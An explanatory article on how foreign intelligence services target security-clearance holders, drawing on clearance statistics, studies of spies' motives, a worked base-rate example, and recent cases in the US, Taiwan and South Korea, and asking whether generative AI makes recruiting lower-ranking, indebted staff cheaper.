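# AI-scaled targeting of cleared personnel for espionage and coercion

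## Security clearances and how spies were recruited before generative AI

Foreign intelligence services, the state agencies that secretly gather information about other countries, learn much of what they know from people. They find somebody with lawful access to secrets and then persuade, pay, deceive or frighten that person into passing them on. Governments defend themselves partly by investigating people before letting them near secret material, and a security clearance is the approval given after that investigation. Recruiting a source used to take a lot of skilled human work. Generative AI can now do some of it, mainly through large language models, which are AI systems trained on text that can write, translate, summarise and hold a conversation. It therefore matters which parts of the job were slow and which were already easy.

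### Who holds a clearance

In the United States, a security clearance is a determination that a person is eligible to see classified information. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023), the holder must also show a "need to know" the particular material and sign a nondisclosure agreement before seeing it. Clearances come in three levels, based on the harm that releasing the information would do to national security. Confidential covers information whose release would cause damage, secret covers serious damage, and top secret covers "exceptionally grave damage". Intelligence sources and methods, and some very sensitive programmes, carry further restrictions.

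A federal agency must sponsor a person for a security clearance, because individuals cannot apply on their own. The agency requests a background investigation and makes the decision. Clearance holders include soldiers, civil servants and contractors' employees, and with few exceptions they must be US citizens. Under the executive order that governs these decisions, a person's history must show, among other things, freedom from "conflicting allegiances and potential for coercion". A separate part of the rules, Guideline F, deals with debt. Investigators therefore look for many of the same weaknesses that foreign recruiters do.

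The latest official figure for the whole government comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) gives a "national security population" of about 5.4 million people on 1 October 2022, roughly one American adult in fifty. About 5 million of them worked for the Defense Department or its contractors. The figure includes people eligible only for a sensitive post, so somewhat fewer could read classified papers. Any total is best treated as approximate, because GAO also checked 305 of the statistics that seven agencies' clearance programmes generated for one quarter of 2024 and found 63 percent of them inaccurate or incomplete.

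Many more people are eligible for access to classified information than have it. ClearanceJobs (2021), a recruitment site for cleared workers, reported from an official count that 4.2 million people were eligible in fiscal year 2019 and 2.9 million of them had access. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) covers a narrower group, the defence population without four intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency. ClearanceJobs puts that group at about 5.5 million eligible people in early fiscal year 2026, of whom 2.2 to 2.4 million had current access. The Council attributes the growth to a hiring surge in the military and federal law enforcement, and its count also includes people who have left but remain eligible.

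More than 3 million Americans have passed security clearance vetting but hold no job that uses it. Some have never handled anything of interest to an adversary. Others recently left sensitive work, remember much of it and are looking for a new job. In the article *Covert Connections*, US Air Force officer Lisenbee cites two intelligence specialists at the Air War College who think that even five-year-old information can be highly valuable to an adversary.

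### What each step of recruitment cost

Intelligence professionals describe recruiting and running spies as a recruitment cycle: finding a possible source, assessing and approaching them, developing the relationship, recruiting them, and handling them. Services label the steps differently, and real cases skip some, but the cycle is a useful guide to where recruiters spent their labour.

Recruitment began with finding potential recruits, and an intelligence officer posted abroad had few quick ways to learn who worked on what. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA) describes finding them as a delicate job for experienced officers, or for trusted agents already inside the target country's institutions, who "painstakingly compiled the target lists".

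To assess a potential recruit, an officer had to judge what the person had access to, what they wanted, how discreet they were, and whether they were bait. A mistake about the last could go undetected for years. The China Project's *TikTok is the focus of U.S. lawmakers* recounts the case of Ed Peng, a courier for China's Ministry of State Security, who from 2015 left $20,000 at a time in hotel rooms and came back to collect memory cards. The supposed source was working with the FBI, which filmed Peng and passed worthless secrets to the ministry for four years without its officers noticing.

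Before generative AI, an intelligence officer approaching a stranger needed a plausible reason to talk, such as a conference, an embassy reception or a shared hobby. The officer also needed the language, the manners and a cover story that would withstand a few questions. If the approach was clumsy, the target might report it to a security office.

Development was the slowest part. The officer spent months, and sometimes years, on one person at a time, offering meals, favours and sympathy and making small, harmless requests. To recruit the person, the officer then had to drop some of the pretence and ask for secrets. If the person refused, the officer could be expelled or, without diplomatic immunity, imprisoned. The China Project writes that the ministry does not send its ranking officers into the United States without that immunity.

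The handler, the officer who directs a recruited source, had to arrange payments and secret communications and keep a frightened person calm for as long as the source produced intelligence. Even meeting was risky. The China Project describes a Chinese officer, working under cover at the San Francisco consulate, who made surveillance easy for the FBI by meeting a recruit in public.

Because an officer could spend a year recruiting one person, intelligence services had to choose targets carefully, and it made sense to pursue diplomats, scientists or other intelligence officers. A supply clerk or junior technician was usually not worth the effort unless they volunteered. The recruitment cycle has never accounted for every source, however. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI, two of the most damaging American spies of the Cold War, both volunteered to Moscow.

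### The move to professional networking sites

In the 2010s, the first half of the recruitment cycle came to take much less effort. People posted their careers on the networking site LinkedIn to attract employers, and foreign intelligence services could read the same pages. William Evanina, then the top US counterintelligence official, called LinkedIn the "ultimate playground for collection", partly because officials often posted their clearance status. Lisenbee adds that the military's transition offices urge departing members to use the site.

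An officer no longer had to be in the target's country or be identifiable as an officer. A persona (a false identity with a name, a photograph and a work history) could send the first message, and if the target reported it, the service lost only an account. FIIA reconstructed the method from the German, French and American cases and from messages that several Finnish foreign-policy academics had received. The persona was typically a consultant, headhunter or think-tank researcher who offered good money for a short report on the target's own subject. In many Western countries, writing the report was legal if it contained nothing confidential. Later requests moved from public sources towards restricted ones, and at some point the persona invited the target to China with all expenses paid. FIIA thinks the service probably made its final assessment of the target's value on that trip.

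Networking sites also widened the pool of potential recruits. Chinese services had traditionally recruited among people of Chinese descent in the West, FIIA writes, and the sites let them reach people with no tie to China. Shared background had helped build trust, and a job offer could serve that purpose instead.

In Kevin Mallory's case, first contact was cheap because it took place on LinkedIn instead of at an embassy reception, but the later steps still required officers, cash and face-to-face meetings. Mallory, a former CIA officer, was out of work, behind on his mortgage and some $200,000 in debt when someone calling himself Richard Yang messaged him in February 2017. He suspected that Yang was a spy but carried on, saying he had to "pay the bills". Yang passed him to a second man, probably an officer of the Ministry of State Security's Shanghai bureau. Mallory travelled to China twice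 and returned with money and equipment for secret communication. In 2019 a Virginia court sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

Even so, a single advertisement could attract many potential recruits. Lisenbee cites an agent for Chinese intelligence whose fake job posting drew more than 400 CVs, 90 percent of them from US military and government personnel with clearances. The applicants identified themselves to the agent and supplied much of the information needed to assess them.

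### How many people foreign services approached

Germany published the best-documented count. On 10 December 2017 Hans-Georg Maassen, head of the domestic intelligence agency, the BfV, said that Chinese agents posing as consultants, headhunters or researchers had targeted more than 10,000 Germans, mainly on LinkedIn, according to the Associated Press report *German intelligence warns of increased Chinese cyberspying* (Grieshaber, 2017). The BBC's *German spy agency warns of Chinese LinkedIn espionage* gives the figure as "at least 10,000". Maassen called the campaign a "broad-based attempt to infiltrate in particular parliaments, ministries and government agencies". The South Tyrolean news site stol.it reported that a BfV project group had found the contact attempts between January and October 2017, and that the agency presumed many more had gone undetected. China denied the accusation the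 next day (DW, *China denies it 'targets Germany's influencers'*, 2017).

The BfV counted 10,000 German nationals, but later accounts wrongly narrow the group. Rodriguez (2018), in *U.S. Government Thinks China Is Using LinkedIn to Enlist American Spies*, describes them as "government workers", and Lisenbee describes them as defence and government practitioners. How many of them had access to secrets is unknown.

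The French figure of about 4,000 is less well sourced. It comes from a leaked intelligence report that *Le Figaro* described in October 2018, and no French agency published it. According to FIIA, fake Chinese LinkedIn accounts had approached 4,000 people, including civil servants and company executives. For Britain, The China Project reports a 2021 government warning that spies had tried to contact more than 10,000 UK nationals, though the warning did not name China. The United States gave no total, but in August 2018 Evanina described "super aggressive" Chinese activity on LinkedIn, with messages sent to thousands of users at a time.

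These numbers all predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. FIIA did mention that a persona could use an AI-generated face, but the messages it describes were stock texts that a person wrote once and sent many times. Mass approaches therefore did not begin with generative AI or need it. The problem persisted, and the Five Eyes partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) returned to it in a joint bulletin in June 2026.

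The counts measure messages, but nobody has published how many recipients answered, took money or handed over a secret. An operation this cheap could continue for years on very few results, so FIIA seems too quick to infer that the campaign worked, from China's point of view, because it was still going on. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former CIA officer who collected 595 known cases of Chinese espionage, told The China Project that the ministry was "just throwing numbers at the problem", and that one spy in the right place can cripple a service. In 37 percent of those cases, he found no sign of tradecraft, the techniques spies use to avoid detection. But a database of known cases overrepresents careless spies, since careful ones are less likely to appear in it.

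### Money, ideology, coercion, ego

Trainers in intelligence and counterintelligence often sort motives for spying into four categories: money, ideology, coercion and ego (MICE). Money covers both greed and financial need. Ideology is belief in the other side's cause or hatred of one's own side. Coercion means obtaining cooperation through threats, such as exposure, prosecution or harm to relatives. Ego is the wish to feel important, clever or properly appreciated.

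The list is useful but rather crude, because motives mix. The offers that FIIA describes combined payment with flattery about the target's expertise, and somebody in Mallory's position, in debt and with a stalled career, might respond to both. Resentment of an employer and loyalty to a friend or lover don't fit neatly under any heading. Coercion often serves more to keep people spying than to get them started, and FIIA notes that the payments a person has already accepted can serve as implied blackmail.

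The list also doesn't describe people who don't yet know that they are dealing with a spy. A retired officer who writes a paid briefing for what looks like a consultancy has an ordinary motive for ordinary work. The four headings come from looking back at people who did spy, so they don't show how many people with debts, grudges or large egos will ever do anything wrong, which is what a security office needs to know.

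Intelligence services have changed their view of money as a motive. FIIA reports that Cold War practice was against relying on it as the main motive, and suggests that recruiters on LinkedIn either thought the risk of doing so was low or expected to manage it later. Ideology had meanwhile lost some of its appeal. If money now starts more conversations than belief does, people short of money become more interesting to recruiters, whatever their rank.

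### What cheaper labour would change

The claim that generative AI would widen the pool of targets rests on how much effort recruitment takes. An intelligence service has reason to pursue someone when p × V is greater than C, where p is the chance that the effort produces a working source, V is the value of what that source could deliver, and C is the officers' time, money and risk of exposure involved. Suppose, for illustration, that developing a prospect takes an officer three months and that one prospect in ten ends up passing secrets. Each source then takes two and a half officer-years, and few junior employees know enough to justify that. If software did most of the searching, writing and chatting, and the officer spent one week on each prospect, each source would take ten weeks of the officer's time at the same success rate. People with modest access would become worth pursuing, and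 those in financial trouble would be natural targets, provided that financial trouble does raise p.

The claim is that AI reduces the labour needed to recruit spies, and so brings lower-ranking, financially stressed staff within reach. Both parts of this claim are open to doubt. Finding and contacting targets already took little labour by 2017, so a large effect would have to come from the middle of the recruitment cycle, where an officer used to build trust with one person at a time. Junior staff were also within reach before. US prosecutors charged two junior Navy sailors with spying for China in 2023, when generative AI tools were new.

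Besides requiring labour, a mass campaign is likely to attract the attention of the other side's counterintelligence, as FIIA points out, and some of the promising replies may come from people working for it. American contractors with cleared staff sent the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency more than 26,000 reports of suspicious contacts in fiscal year 2022, some of them linked to social media. If messages became cheaper to send, recruiters would send more of them and contractors would file more reports.

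## How often money trouble lies behind espionage

Only foreign intelligence services know how many of their approaches fail, so nobody else can directly measure whether debt raises p, the chance that an approach produces a working source. The next best evidence is a record of people who did spy, and the longest such record is American.

### Motives in the American cases

The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, a Pentagon research office, keeps a database of Americans who spied. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) uses it to compare 209 people. Most were convicted of espionage or a closely related offence. The rest defected, died, received immunity or otherwise avoided conviction, but the evidence against them was clear. The centre's researchers worked mainly from newspapers, biographies and published case histories. Several coders followed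 a detailed codebook to record each person's background, methods and motives, and ranked the motives when there was more than one. Herbig calls that ranking "necessarily a subjective judgment".

The table shows the number of people by sole or main motive and by the period in which they began spying.

| Only or main motive | 1947–1979 (68 people) | 1980–1989 (74 people) | 1990–2015 (67 people) | Share of all 209 |
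|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 | 49% |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 | 25% |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 | 13% |
| Ingratiation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 9% |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2% |

Money is the most common motive in every period, though after 1990 by only one person. "Divided loyalties" means putting another country or cause ahead of the United States, and "ingratiation" means spying to please someone, such as a lover, a relative or a handler. Money's lead was widest in the 1980s, when many young servicemen tried to sell secrets and often failed. Part of the later decline comes from a change in the kinds of cases in the database. Classic espionage, meaning passing protected national security information to a foreign government, made up 95 percent of the 1980s cases and 78 percent of the later ones. More of the remaining cases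 involved leakers, unregistered foreign agents and people who broke export controls, who often had other motives.

Money was a motive for 37 of the 67 people in the most recent group in Herbig's study, or 55 percent. The 28 percent given in the study's summary is money's share of the 134 motives recorded for that group, since each person could have several. Across all three periods, money was among the motives of 136 of the 209 people, about two in three.

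Coercion was the main motive for only five people, all of whom began before 1980, and played some part for eleven. Herbig attributes the decline to the fall of the Berlin Wall, after which Eastern European services could no longer threaten relatives trapped behind the Iron Curtain, and to Americans' growing acceptance of homosexuality, as a result of which the threat of exposing it stopped being effective. The figures cover Americans, who in the early decades spied mostly for the Soviet Union, and are a poor guide to places where a hostile service can reach a person's family.

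*The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), a newer study from the same centre, examined a narrower group of 83 people who took Defense Department material without permission, whether or not they passed it on. All were arrested after November 1985 and had been convicted or had pleaded guilty by the end of 2017. Two researchers coded each case separately, and a third settled any remaining disagreements. Money was again the most common motive, followed by ideology.

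The same researchers then looked for warning signs visible before arrest. They split the US government's 13 clearance guidelines into 75 specific grounds for refusing a clearance and checked each person's conduct against them. Financial problems, which fall under Guideline F, were among the least common matches. The most common were foreign ties, personal conduct and the mishandling of protected information, though mishandling is to be expected in people who were taking documents.

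Money was the leading motive, yet few of these people had shown the kind of money trouble that counts against a clearance. One reason may be that press reports and court papers seldom include a defendant's credit history. Another is that a person can want money badly while paying every bill on time.

European evidence is thinner. The Swedish Defence Research Agency studied 70 people convicted of espionage in Europe between 2008 and 2024, using open sources and interviews. According to Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe*, more than half of them received money, and recruiters coerced some, often with threats. Two thirds of the cases were linked to Russia, and Nordic Defence Sector reports that much of the activity was in the Baltic region, particularly Estonia. Payment doesn't establish motive, since a spy driven by belief may still accept expenses. Some people who spy for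 money are also never paid. Among Americans who began spying after 1990 and whose payments are known, 68 percent received nothing, often because the authorities caught them before they could sell.

### Need and greed

Money as a motive includes both financial need and the desire for more money, and Herbig's data separate the two only roughly. In the six months before they began spying, 68 of the 209 people (33 percent) reportedly had trouble with debt. Colleagues or friends described 36 (17 percent) as greedy or as wanting money, and 22 (11 percent) as financially irresponsible. For 16 people (8 percent), an immediate financial crisis appears to have set off the espionage. One person can fall into several of these categories, so the percentages cannot be added together.

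Only 68 people had reported debts, so at least half of the 136 who spied partly for money had no debt trouble on the public record. Some of them probably had debts that no journalist or investigator mentioned, so the 33 percent figure may be too low. Even so, it is far from the popular picture of the typical spy as a desperate borrower.

The same person can also spy out of both need and greed. Aldrich Ames of the CIA first sold secrets for $50,000 to clear his debts, but went on to earn more than a million dollars. He later said he had done it because of what the money meant about him: "It said Rick Ames was not a failure". A psychiatrist cited by Herbig interviewed three other Americans who had spied for money and concluded that the underlying motive was usually fear of failure. Jareh Dalke, who was arrested in Denver after dealing with an undercover agent, asked for $85,000 and cited $237,000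 in debts, but also expressed unhappiness with American society, according to SecurityWeek.

The case of Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, shows how money can be mixed with other motives. Tai Shen Kuo, a businessman secretly working for a Chinese official, took Bergersen to restaurants, paid for trips to Las Vegas and covered his gambling there. Kuo also held out the prospect of a partnership in a defence consultancy after Bergersen left government. Bergersen believed that the information he gave Kuo was going to Taiwan. Herbig puts money first among Bergersen's motives, followed by the wish to please a generous friend and the hope of a better career. Bergersen denied that money was the reason and blamed addictions to alcohol and gambling. A credit check might have picked up the gambling, but it would have been less likely to reveal his hope of a consulting career, which many officials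 share.

### Convicted spies are not a random sample

Herbig acknowledges that the database leaves out spies who were never caught, which may skew the figures on money. Of the 209 Americans, 44 showed unexplained affluence while they were spying, and investigators sometimes caught people by analysing their finances. An unpaid spy leaves less for them to find. Walter Kendall Myers, a State Department official, and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for three decades without taking money. If spies like them escape detection more often than paid ones, the true share who spy for money is lower than the recorded one.

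Hindsight may also inflate the debt figure. After an arrest for espionage, reporters look for unpaid loans and a failing marriage, but few people examine the finances of loyal colleagues, so debt is more likely to come to light among spies. Herbig also had no comparison group of clearance holders who never spied. Without knowing how many of them had trouble with debt, the finding that a third of spies did cannot show whether debt makes spying more likely.

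### A base rate worked through

A base rate is how common something is in a whole population before anyone considers a warning sign. The base rate of espionage is very low, which changes how much weight a warning sign deserves. All the inputs in the following example are invented round numbers, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

Suppose 4 million people hold clearances and 400,000 of them, one in ten, are in serious debt. Suppose also that ten clearance holders start spying each year and that five of the ten are in serious debt. Then:

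- among the indebted, the yearly risk is 5 ÷ 400,000, or 1 in 80,000;
- among the other 3.6 million, it is 5 ÷ 3,600,000, or 1 in 720,000.

People in serious debt are nine times as likely to spy as others, but only 1 in 80,000 of them does so in a given year. Over twenty years of serious debt, the chance would be about 1 in 4,000. Debt would remain a poor predictor even if many spies go undetected. If there were ten times as many spies, half of them in debt, the yearly risk among the indebted would rise to 1 in 8,000.

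The factor of nine is fragile, because it comes from two shares that nobody knows well. If s is the share of spies who are in debt and d is the share of all clearance holders who are, the ratio between the two risks is very nearly

[s ÷ (1 − s)] ÷ [d ÷ (1 − d)].

If half of spies and a tenth of clearance holders had trouble with debt, clearance holders with debt trouble would be nine times as likely to spy as those without it. The half is an invented figure, and replacing it with Herbig's one third lowers the ratio to 4.5. If a quarter of clearance holders also had "trouble with debt" in the loose sense used by friends and newspapers, the ratio would be 1.5, and if a third did, debt would not help distinguish spies from other clearance holders. A serious estimate would have to define debt trouble the same way for both groups.

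The example shows why an employer can't use debt as a test of loyalty. Dismissing everybody in serious debt would remove five spies a year along with 399,995 loyal people, and it would leave the other five spies in place. Investigating the indebted would work only slightly better. An inquiry that identified nine in ten spies and accused only one in a hundred innocent people would flag about 4,000 innocent people among the 400,000, along with four or five spies.

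An employer can still sensibly act on an employee's debts if the response is mild. The clearance system already uses credit checks, which cost little per person. Offering debt counselling or an emergency loan does no harm to the 79,999 who were never going to spy, and it may also help the one who was. Treating debt as a welfare problem is useful even if the employer can't tell who is dangerous.

Mistakes matter much less to a recruiter than to an employer. An employer's wrong suspicion may end someone's career, while a recruiter who writes to an indebted person who isn't interested usually just gets no reply. A filter too crude for an employer to act on could therefore still be useful to a foreign service, and more so as messages get cheaper.

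But the ninefold figure would overstate what a recruiter gains by targeting people in debt. The yearly risk combines the chance that somebody volunteers or is approached with the chance that the person then agrees to spy. If recruiters already approached indebted people three times as often as others, indebted people would only need to be three times as likely to agree to produce a ninefold difference. Sixty percent of the people in Herbig's recent cases volunteered, and family or friends recruited two fifths of the rest, so a foreign intelligence service recruited only about one in four. Debt may matter a great deal to a volunteer's decision even if no recruiter knew about it.

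Debt also says nothing about access, so an indebted clerk with nothing useful to pass on remains a poor prospect.

### Debts to the recruiter in Taiwan

Taiwan's cases are the clearest evidence that foreign services use debt deliberately. In January 2025 its main intelligence agency, the National Security Bureau, reported that the number of people prosecuted for Chinese espionage had risen from 16 in 2021 to 64 in 2024. Radio Free Asia's *Taiwan says 85% of national security cases involve retired army, police* (2025) reports that 28 of the 64 were serving members of the armed forces and 15 were veterans. The 85 percent in the headline came from a spokesperson for the government's Mainland Affairs Council and refers to national security cases with some involvement of retired soldiers or police. Veterans were only 23 percent of the people prosecuted in 2024, probably because one retired officer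 can bring in several serving ones. The case counts fit that explanation, as the Jamestown Foundation's *Taiwan Exposes More PRC Military Infiltration Cases* puts the 64 defendants in just 15 cases.

The Bureau said that online platforms or underground banks offer loans to soldiers in financial difficulty, who in return pass on secrets, sign pledges of loyalty to China or recruit others. A defence ministry report that April named debts to loan sharks, along with bribery and blackmail, among the usual means of gaining a hold over serving personnel, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The report said that retired service members working for Beijing relied mainly on organised crime, illegal lenders, temples and civic groups to infiltrate the armed forces.

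Prosecutors accused three serving officers of giving national security information to a man surnamed Huang, who ran an illegal bank aimed at soldiers short of money. They said that when the officers couldn't repay him, Huang offered to take intelligence instead and passed it to China. He was still on the run when the television report, carried on Dailymotion, aired. Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense (2024) announced another case on 2 January 2024, in which the suspect had allegedly tried to build a spy network through an underground loan house. Reports from servicemen helped expose it.

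A lender of this kind doesn't need to search for people in debt, because they come to the lender, much as cleared applicants came to the fake job advertisement that Lisenbee described. They reveal how much trouble they are in when they apply. The loan then creates a new obligation, which is a stronger hold than a consultant's fee because the target can turn down a further fee but still owes the debt. American coders would probably have trouble classifying such a case. The soldier spies to get out of debt and is pressured by the person who arranged the loan, so the case fits both money and coercion in Herbig's categories.

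Chinese services used to concentrate on retired generals in Taiwan but now approach ordinary soldiers too, security experts say in *CCP's infiltration of Taiwan's military broadens to include rank-and-file soldiers* (FTV News, 2026). The agents often begin with a loan and later offer to waive the debt or the interest in exchange for information. The experts said that even information about morale in a junior unit is useful, because it helps China judge how well the unit would fight. Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense lists "debt bondage" among China's habitual methods in *Enemy Threats and R.O.C. Armed Forces Preparedness* (2025) and describes the recruiting as broad, indiscriminate and cheap. Human lenders can do all of this with ordinary messaging, without AI.

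These accounts come from a government with good reason to publicise the threat. They establish that recruiters use loans, but the published counts group defendants by military status and do not show how many were in debt. A base-rate calculation would need the number of soldiers who borrowed from the same lenders and refused to spy, which the accounts do not give.

### A gambling debt in South Korea

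In April 2022 South Korean authorities announced the arrest of an army captain and a businessman who ran a cryptocurrency exchange. Police said a North Korean agent had paid both in cryptocurrency to help get into a military computer system, and that both knew who they were dealing with (DW, *S. Korea arrests businessman, army captain on spying charges*, 2022). The captain allegedly handed over login information for a military command-and-control system (AP, *2 S Koreans arrested for spying for N Korea, paid in crypto*, 2022).

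Forkast reported that the captain had run up debts through a gambling addiction and received about 48 million won in Bitcoin, then worth some $38,000. It said the captain met the North Korean on a social network in 2020. But according to Yang's *Active Duty Officer Recruited by North Korea, Military Secrets Also Leaked*, the military's counterintelligence command said that a civilian friend from university introduced them around March of that year, and that the captain went along for economic gain. The command called it the first case of North Korean hackers recruiting a serving soldier. However they met, the captain was in debt before the photographs of military material in November 2021.

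The businessman received far more, about $600,000 by the prosecutors' estimate and $487,000 by the figure given in court. DL News' *Crypto exchange staffer jailed for selling military secrets to North Korea* describes him as an employee of the exchange who persuaded the captain to wear a hidden camera on a military base. South Korea's Supreme Court upheld his four-year sentence. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that the captain had earlier received ten years and a fine, and that the judge believed personal financial gain had motivated the defendants.

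In this case, the person with the access was a gambler in debt, who sold entry to a sensitive military network for roughly the price of a car. The go-between received the larger reward. This is consistent with the idea that people in debt will sell access for less, though one case can't establish it. Many other people with gambling debts were serving in the same army, and nothing in the reporting suggests that they sold anything.

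### The US Army's warning of November 2025

On 13 November 2025, the day after a record-long US government shutdown ended, Lieutenant General Anthony Hale, the Army's deputy chief of staff for intelligence, wrote to more than 1.1 million soldiers and civilian employees. He warned that foreign intelligence entities were posing online as consulting firms, recruiters and think tanks. He said they were looking, "especially" in the context of the shutdown, for people who were seeking new jobs, "expressing dissatisfaction or describing financial insecurity", and were offering jobs or "easy" money for writing papers or providing information. Hale cited the imprisonment of the former soldier Korbein Schultz as a warning and asked anyone who received such an approach to report it within 24 hours. *Army's Top Spy Warns of Growing Threat* (Lowe, 2025) includes the full text.

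Before the shutdown, the Defense Department had spent months dismissing some civilian employees and inducing thousands more to leave, according to Defense One's *Foreign spies see opportunity in fed workers' uncertainty, Army warns* (2025). An Army message of June 2024 had already warned of payments out of proportion to the work, such as $1,000 for a two-page paper. The Army later added financial insecurity to this warning about generous offers from strangers.

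Hale's message is good evidence that the Army's senior intelligence officer believed recruiters were looking for people in money trouble. It contains no evidence about how often such people agree. Hale named no country, gave no count of approaches, and did not mention AI.

A shutdown also makes financial insecurity a weaker sign of who might become a spy. People who were solvent a month earlier, and will be again a month later, can run short of cash when their pay is lost or late. If the 400,000 indebted clearance holders in the invented example became 1.2 million for a few weeks, most of the newcomers would be nothing like a gambler who owes money to an illegal lender. A recruiter would find many more people complaining about money online but would have a harder time telling which of them might sell a secret. The Army avoided having to guess by writing to all 1.1 million people at once.

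## Service members recruited for pay: the court record

Criminal cases show how a particular person came to sell something, including the order of events and the price, which counts of approaches and tables of motives leave out. Of six recent American cases, four involve service members who sold military information or equipment to buyers in China. The other two are useful for comparison. David Slater, a retired Army officer, gave secrets to somebody he had met on a dating site and apparently took no money for them. John Kurrle, a defence contractor, let other people use his name and clearance to apply for jobs.

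### Korbein Schultz

Schultz, the soldier whose imprisonment Hale cited in the Army's warning, was a sergeant and intelligence analyst. In the spring or early summer of 2022, shortly after he received a top secret clearance, a stranger contacted him through a freelance work website. The stranger posed as a client from a geopolitical consulting firm, according to the Justice Department's announcement of his sentence.

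The Justice Department's indictment, *United States of America v. Korbein Schultz* (2024), describes how a client's requests to Schultz progressed from policy analysis to classified information. On 25 June the client gave him a first assignment that could have come from any think tank, asking what the United States could learn from Russia's war in Ukraine about defending Taiwan, and soon paid $200 for a draft. On 8 July Schultz told the client that he would like a long-term partnership. Four days later the client asked for material that was not public and warned that public material would earn less. On 26 July the client asked about HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher, and Schultz sent a document the same day. On 27 July the client offered more money for classified information, and Schultz said he would try to get it. This was 32 days after the first assignment, whereas an intelligence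 officer working face to face might have taken a year to get that far.

Schultz received about 14 payments totalling roughly $42,000 between July 2022 and October 2023. This averaged about $2,600 a month, a large supplement to a sergeant's pay. The client told him that documents marked "controlled unclassified information", a label for restricted but not classified material, usually sold for $1,000 each. Schultz sent at least 92 documents, for an average of about $460 each.

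Schultz was a less valuable source than his clearance suggested. The material he sent was restricted but unclassified, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Army Intelligence Analyst Pleads Guilty to Charges of Conspiracy*, and in March 2023 he told the client that classified documents were harder to find. By then the client had been looking for someone with better access for several months. Schultz had suggested a friend, another Army analyst, assigned to the command responsible for China and its region, and had passed on a paper by the friend, which the client found "too simple".

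Training and warnings did not stop Schultz, whose job included teaching his unit how to handle classified documents. Around February 2023, after at least nine payments, he signed a memorandum acknowledging that he had to report any such approach within 24 hours. On 10 August 2023 he and the client discussed the arrests of two Navy sailors accused of spying for China. The client told him they must be more careful, and he accepted another $4,500 that October. Agents arrested him in March 2024. He pleaded guilty to every charge and received 84 months in prison. The department did not explain in these documents how investigators found him.

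The documents also contain nothing about debt. The closest reference is a message from August 2022, in which Schultz hoped for a higher payment because "I need to get my other BMW back!" A lender might have repossessed the car, or he might have sold it. A young sergeant with two BMWs had probably been living beyond his means, but the remark sounds at least as much like greed as financial need, and prosecutors did not pursue the question.

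### Jian Zhao

Zhao, 37, was a supply sergeant in an artillery brigade at Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington state. Intelligence officers used to consider people in such jobs hardly worth cultivating. He was eligible to see material only up to the secret level, but he managed the records for more than $55 million worth of Army property, which gave him access to computers and hard drives.

Zhao pleaded guilty on 23 November 2026 to conspiring to gather and transfer national defence information, which carries a maximum sentence of ten years. Scott Bradford, the US attorney for Oregon, said in the Justice Department's *Active-Duty U.S. Army Sergeant Pleads Guilty in Conspiracy* (2026) that Zhao had exploited his access "for personal profit".

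Prosecutors say that Ruoyu Duan, a former soldier living in Oregon, recruited Zhao and other serving personnel and helped arrange payments from buyers in China, according to KIRO 7's *JBLM soldier pleads guilty to conspiring to send sensitive U.S. military information* (2026). Duan has also pleaded guilty. A third defendant, Captain Li Tian, allegedly initiated contact himself. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that in November 2021 he began emailing someone in China, introduced himself as Duan's friend and said he was looking for a job. Duan moved money out of accounts in China to pay Tian and other clearance holders, according to the indictment described in OPB's *US Army soldiers in Oregon and Washington indicted for theft* (2025).

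Liman and Beck, reporters for the court-records newsletter Court Watch, write that a broker in China messaged Zhao on the app WeChat in October 2023, claimed to be a friend of Duan's, and asked what Zhao had to sell. The broker used Duan's name to approach Zhao, much as Schultz's recruiter had used a false consultancy.

In the Justice Department's *United States v. Jian Zhao* (2025), prosecutors describe Zhao setting prices and sending a contact in China to find buyers who would meet them. In July 2024 he offered an Army computer for $1,800 and agreed to sell 20 government hard drives for $10,000, though he said he did not know what was on them. In late August he offered ten more drives, labeled secret and top secret, for $8,000. In September the buyer of the first batch complained that only 19 drives had arrived, three of them corrupted, and reduced the last payment. Zhao said he would never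 sell to that buyer again.

By October Zhao was selling documents. His starting price for anything about HIMARS was $3,000 to $4,000, and he refused to discuss one document that a buyer valued at $2,000. On Sunday 27 October a camera in his office filmed him scanning a missile document with his phone. He received $4,500 for that and a second document, on a multinational exercise. Both carried the same restricted label as much of Schultz's material, but Zhao got about $2,250 apiece, while Schultz's client had quoted $1,000. Shortly before the sale, Zhao asked his contact whether he knew how risky this was, and the contact replied that in Zhao's position he "would not dare".

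Prosecutors traced at least $15,000 to Zhao between August and December 2024. His plea covers November 2021 to March 2025, but he agreed to forfeit only $17,500, according to *US Army sergeant pleads guilty in plot to sell military secrets* (Hoffman, 2026). Either he sold little before August 2024 or prosecutors could prove little from that period. Agents also found about $30,000 in cash at his home, and he gave up his claim to it.

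The charges do not show what first drew investigators to Zhao, and they contain nothing about debts. His bargaining suggests he was not desperate. He turned down offers, and in August 2024 he said he was in no hurry to sell the ten labelled drives.

### Jinchao Wei and Wenheng Zhao

The two sailors whose arrests alarmed Schultz's client were Jinchao Wei and Wenheng Zhao (not the Army sergeant named Zhao). Liman and Beck draw on court filings in their account of the sailors, but their figures need some care. They report Schultz's prison sentence as eight years, while the Justice Department reports 84 months, or seven years.

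Wei was a machinist's mate on the USS Essex, an amphibious warship. In February 2022 he began talking on social media to a man who described himself as a naval enthusiast and worked for a Chinese state-owned shipbuilder. Wei soon told another sailor that he suspected the man was an intelligence officer and that what the man wanted was obviously espionage. The sailor advised him to delete the contact, but Wei moved the conversation to an encrypted app and sold the man thousands of pages, including more than 60 technical and operating manuals. A jury convicted him in 2025, and he was sentenced to sixteen and a half years in prison.

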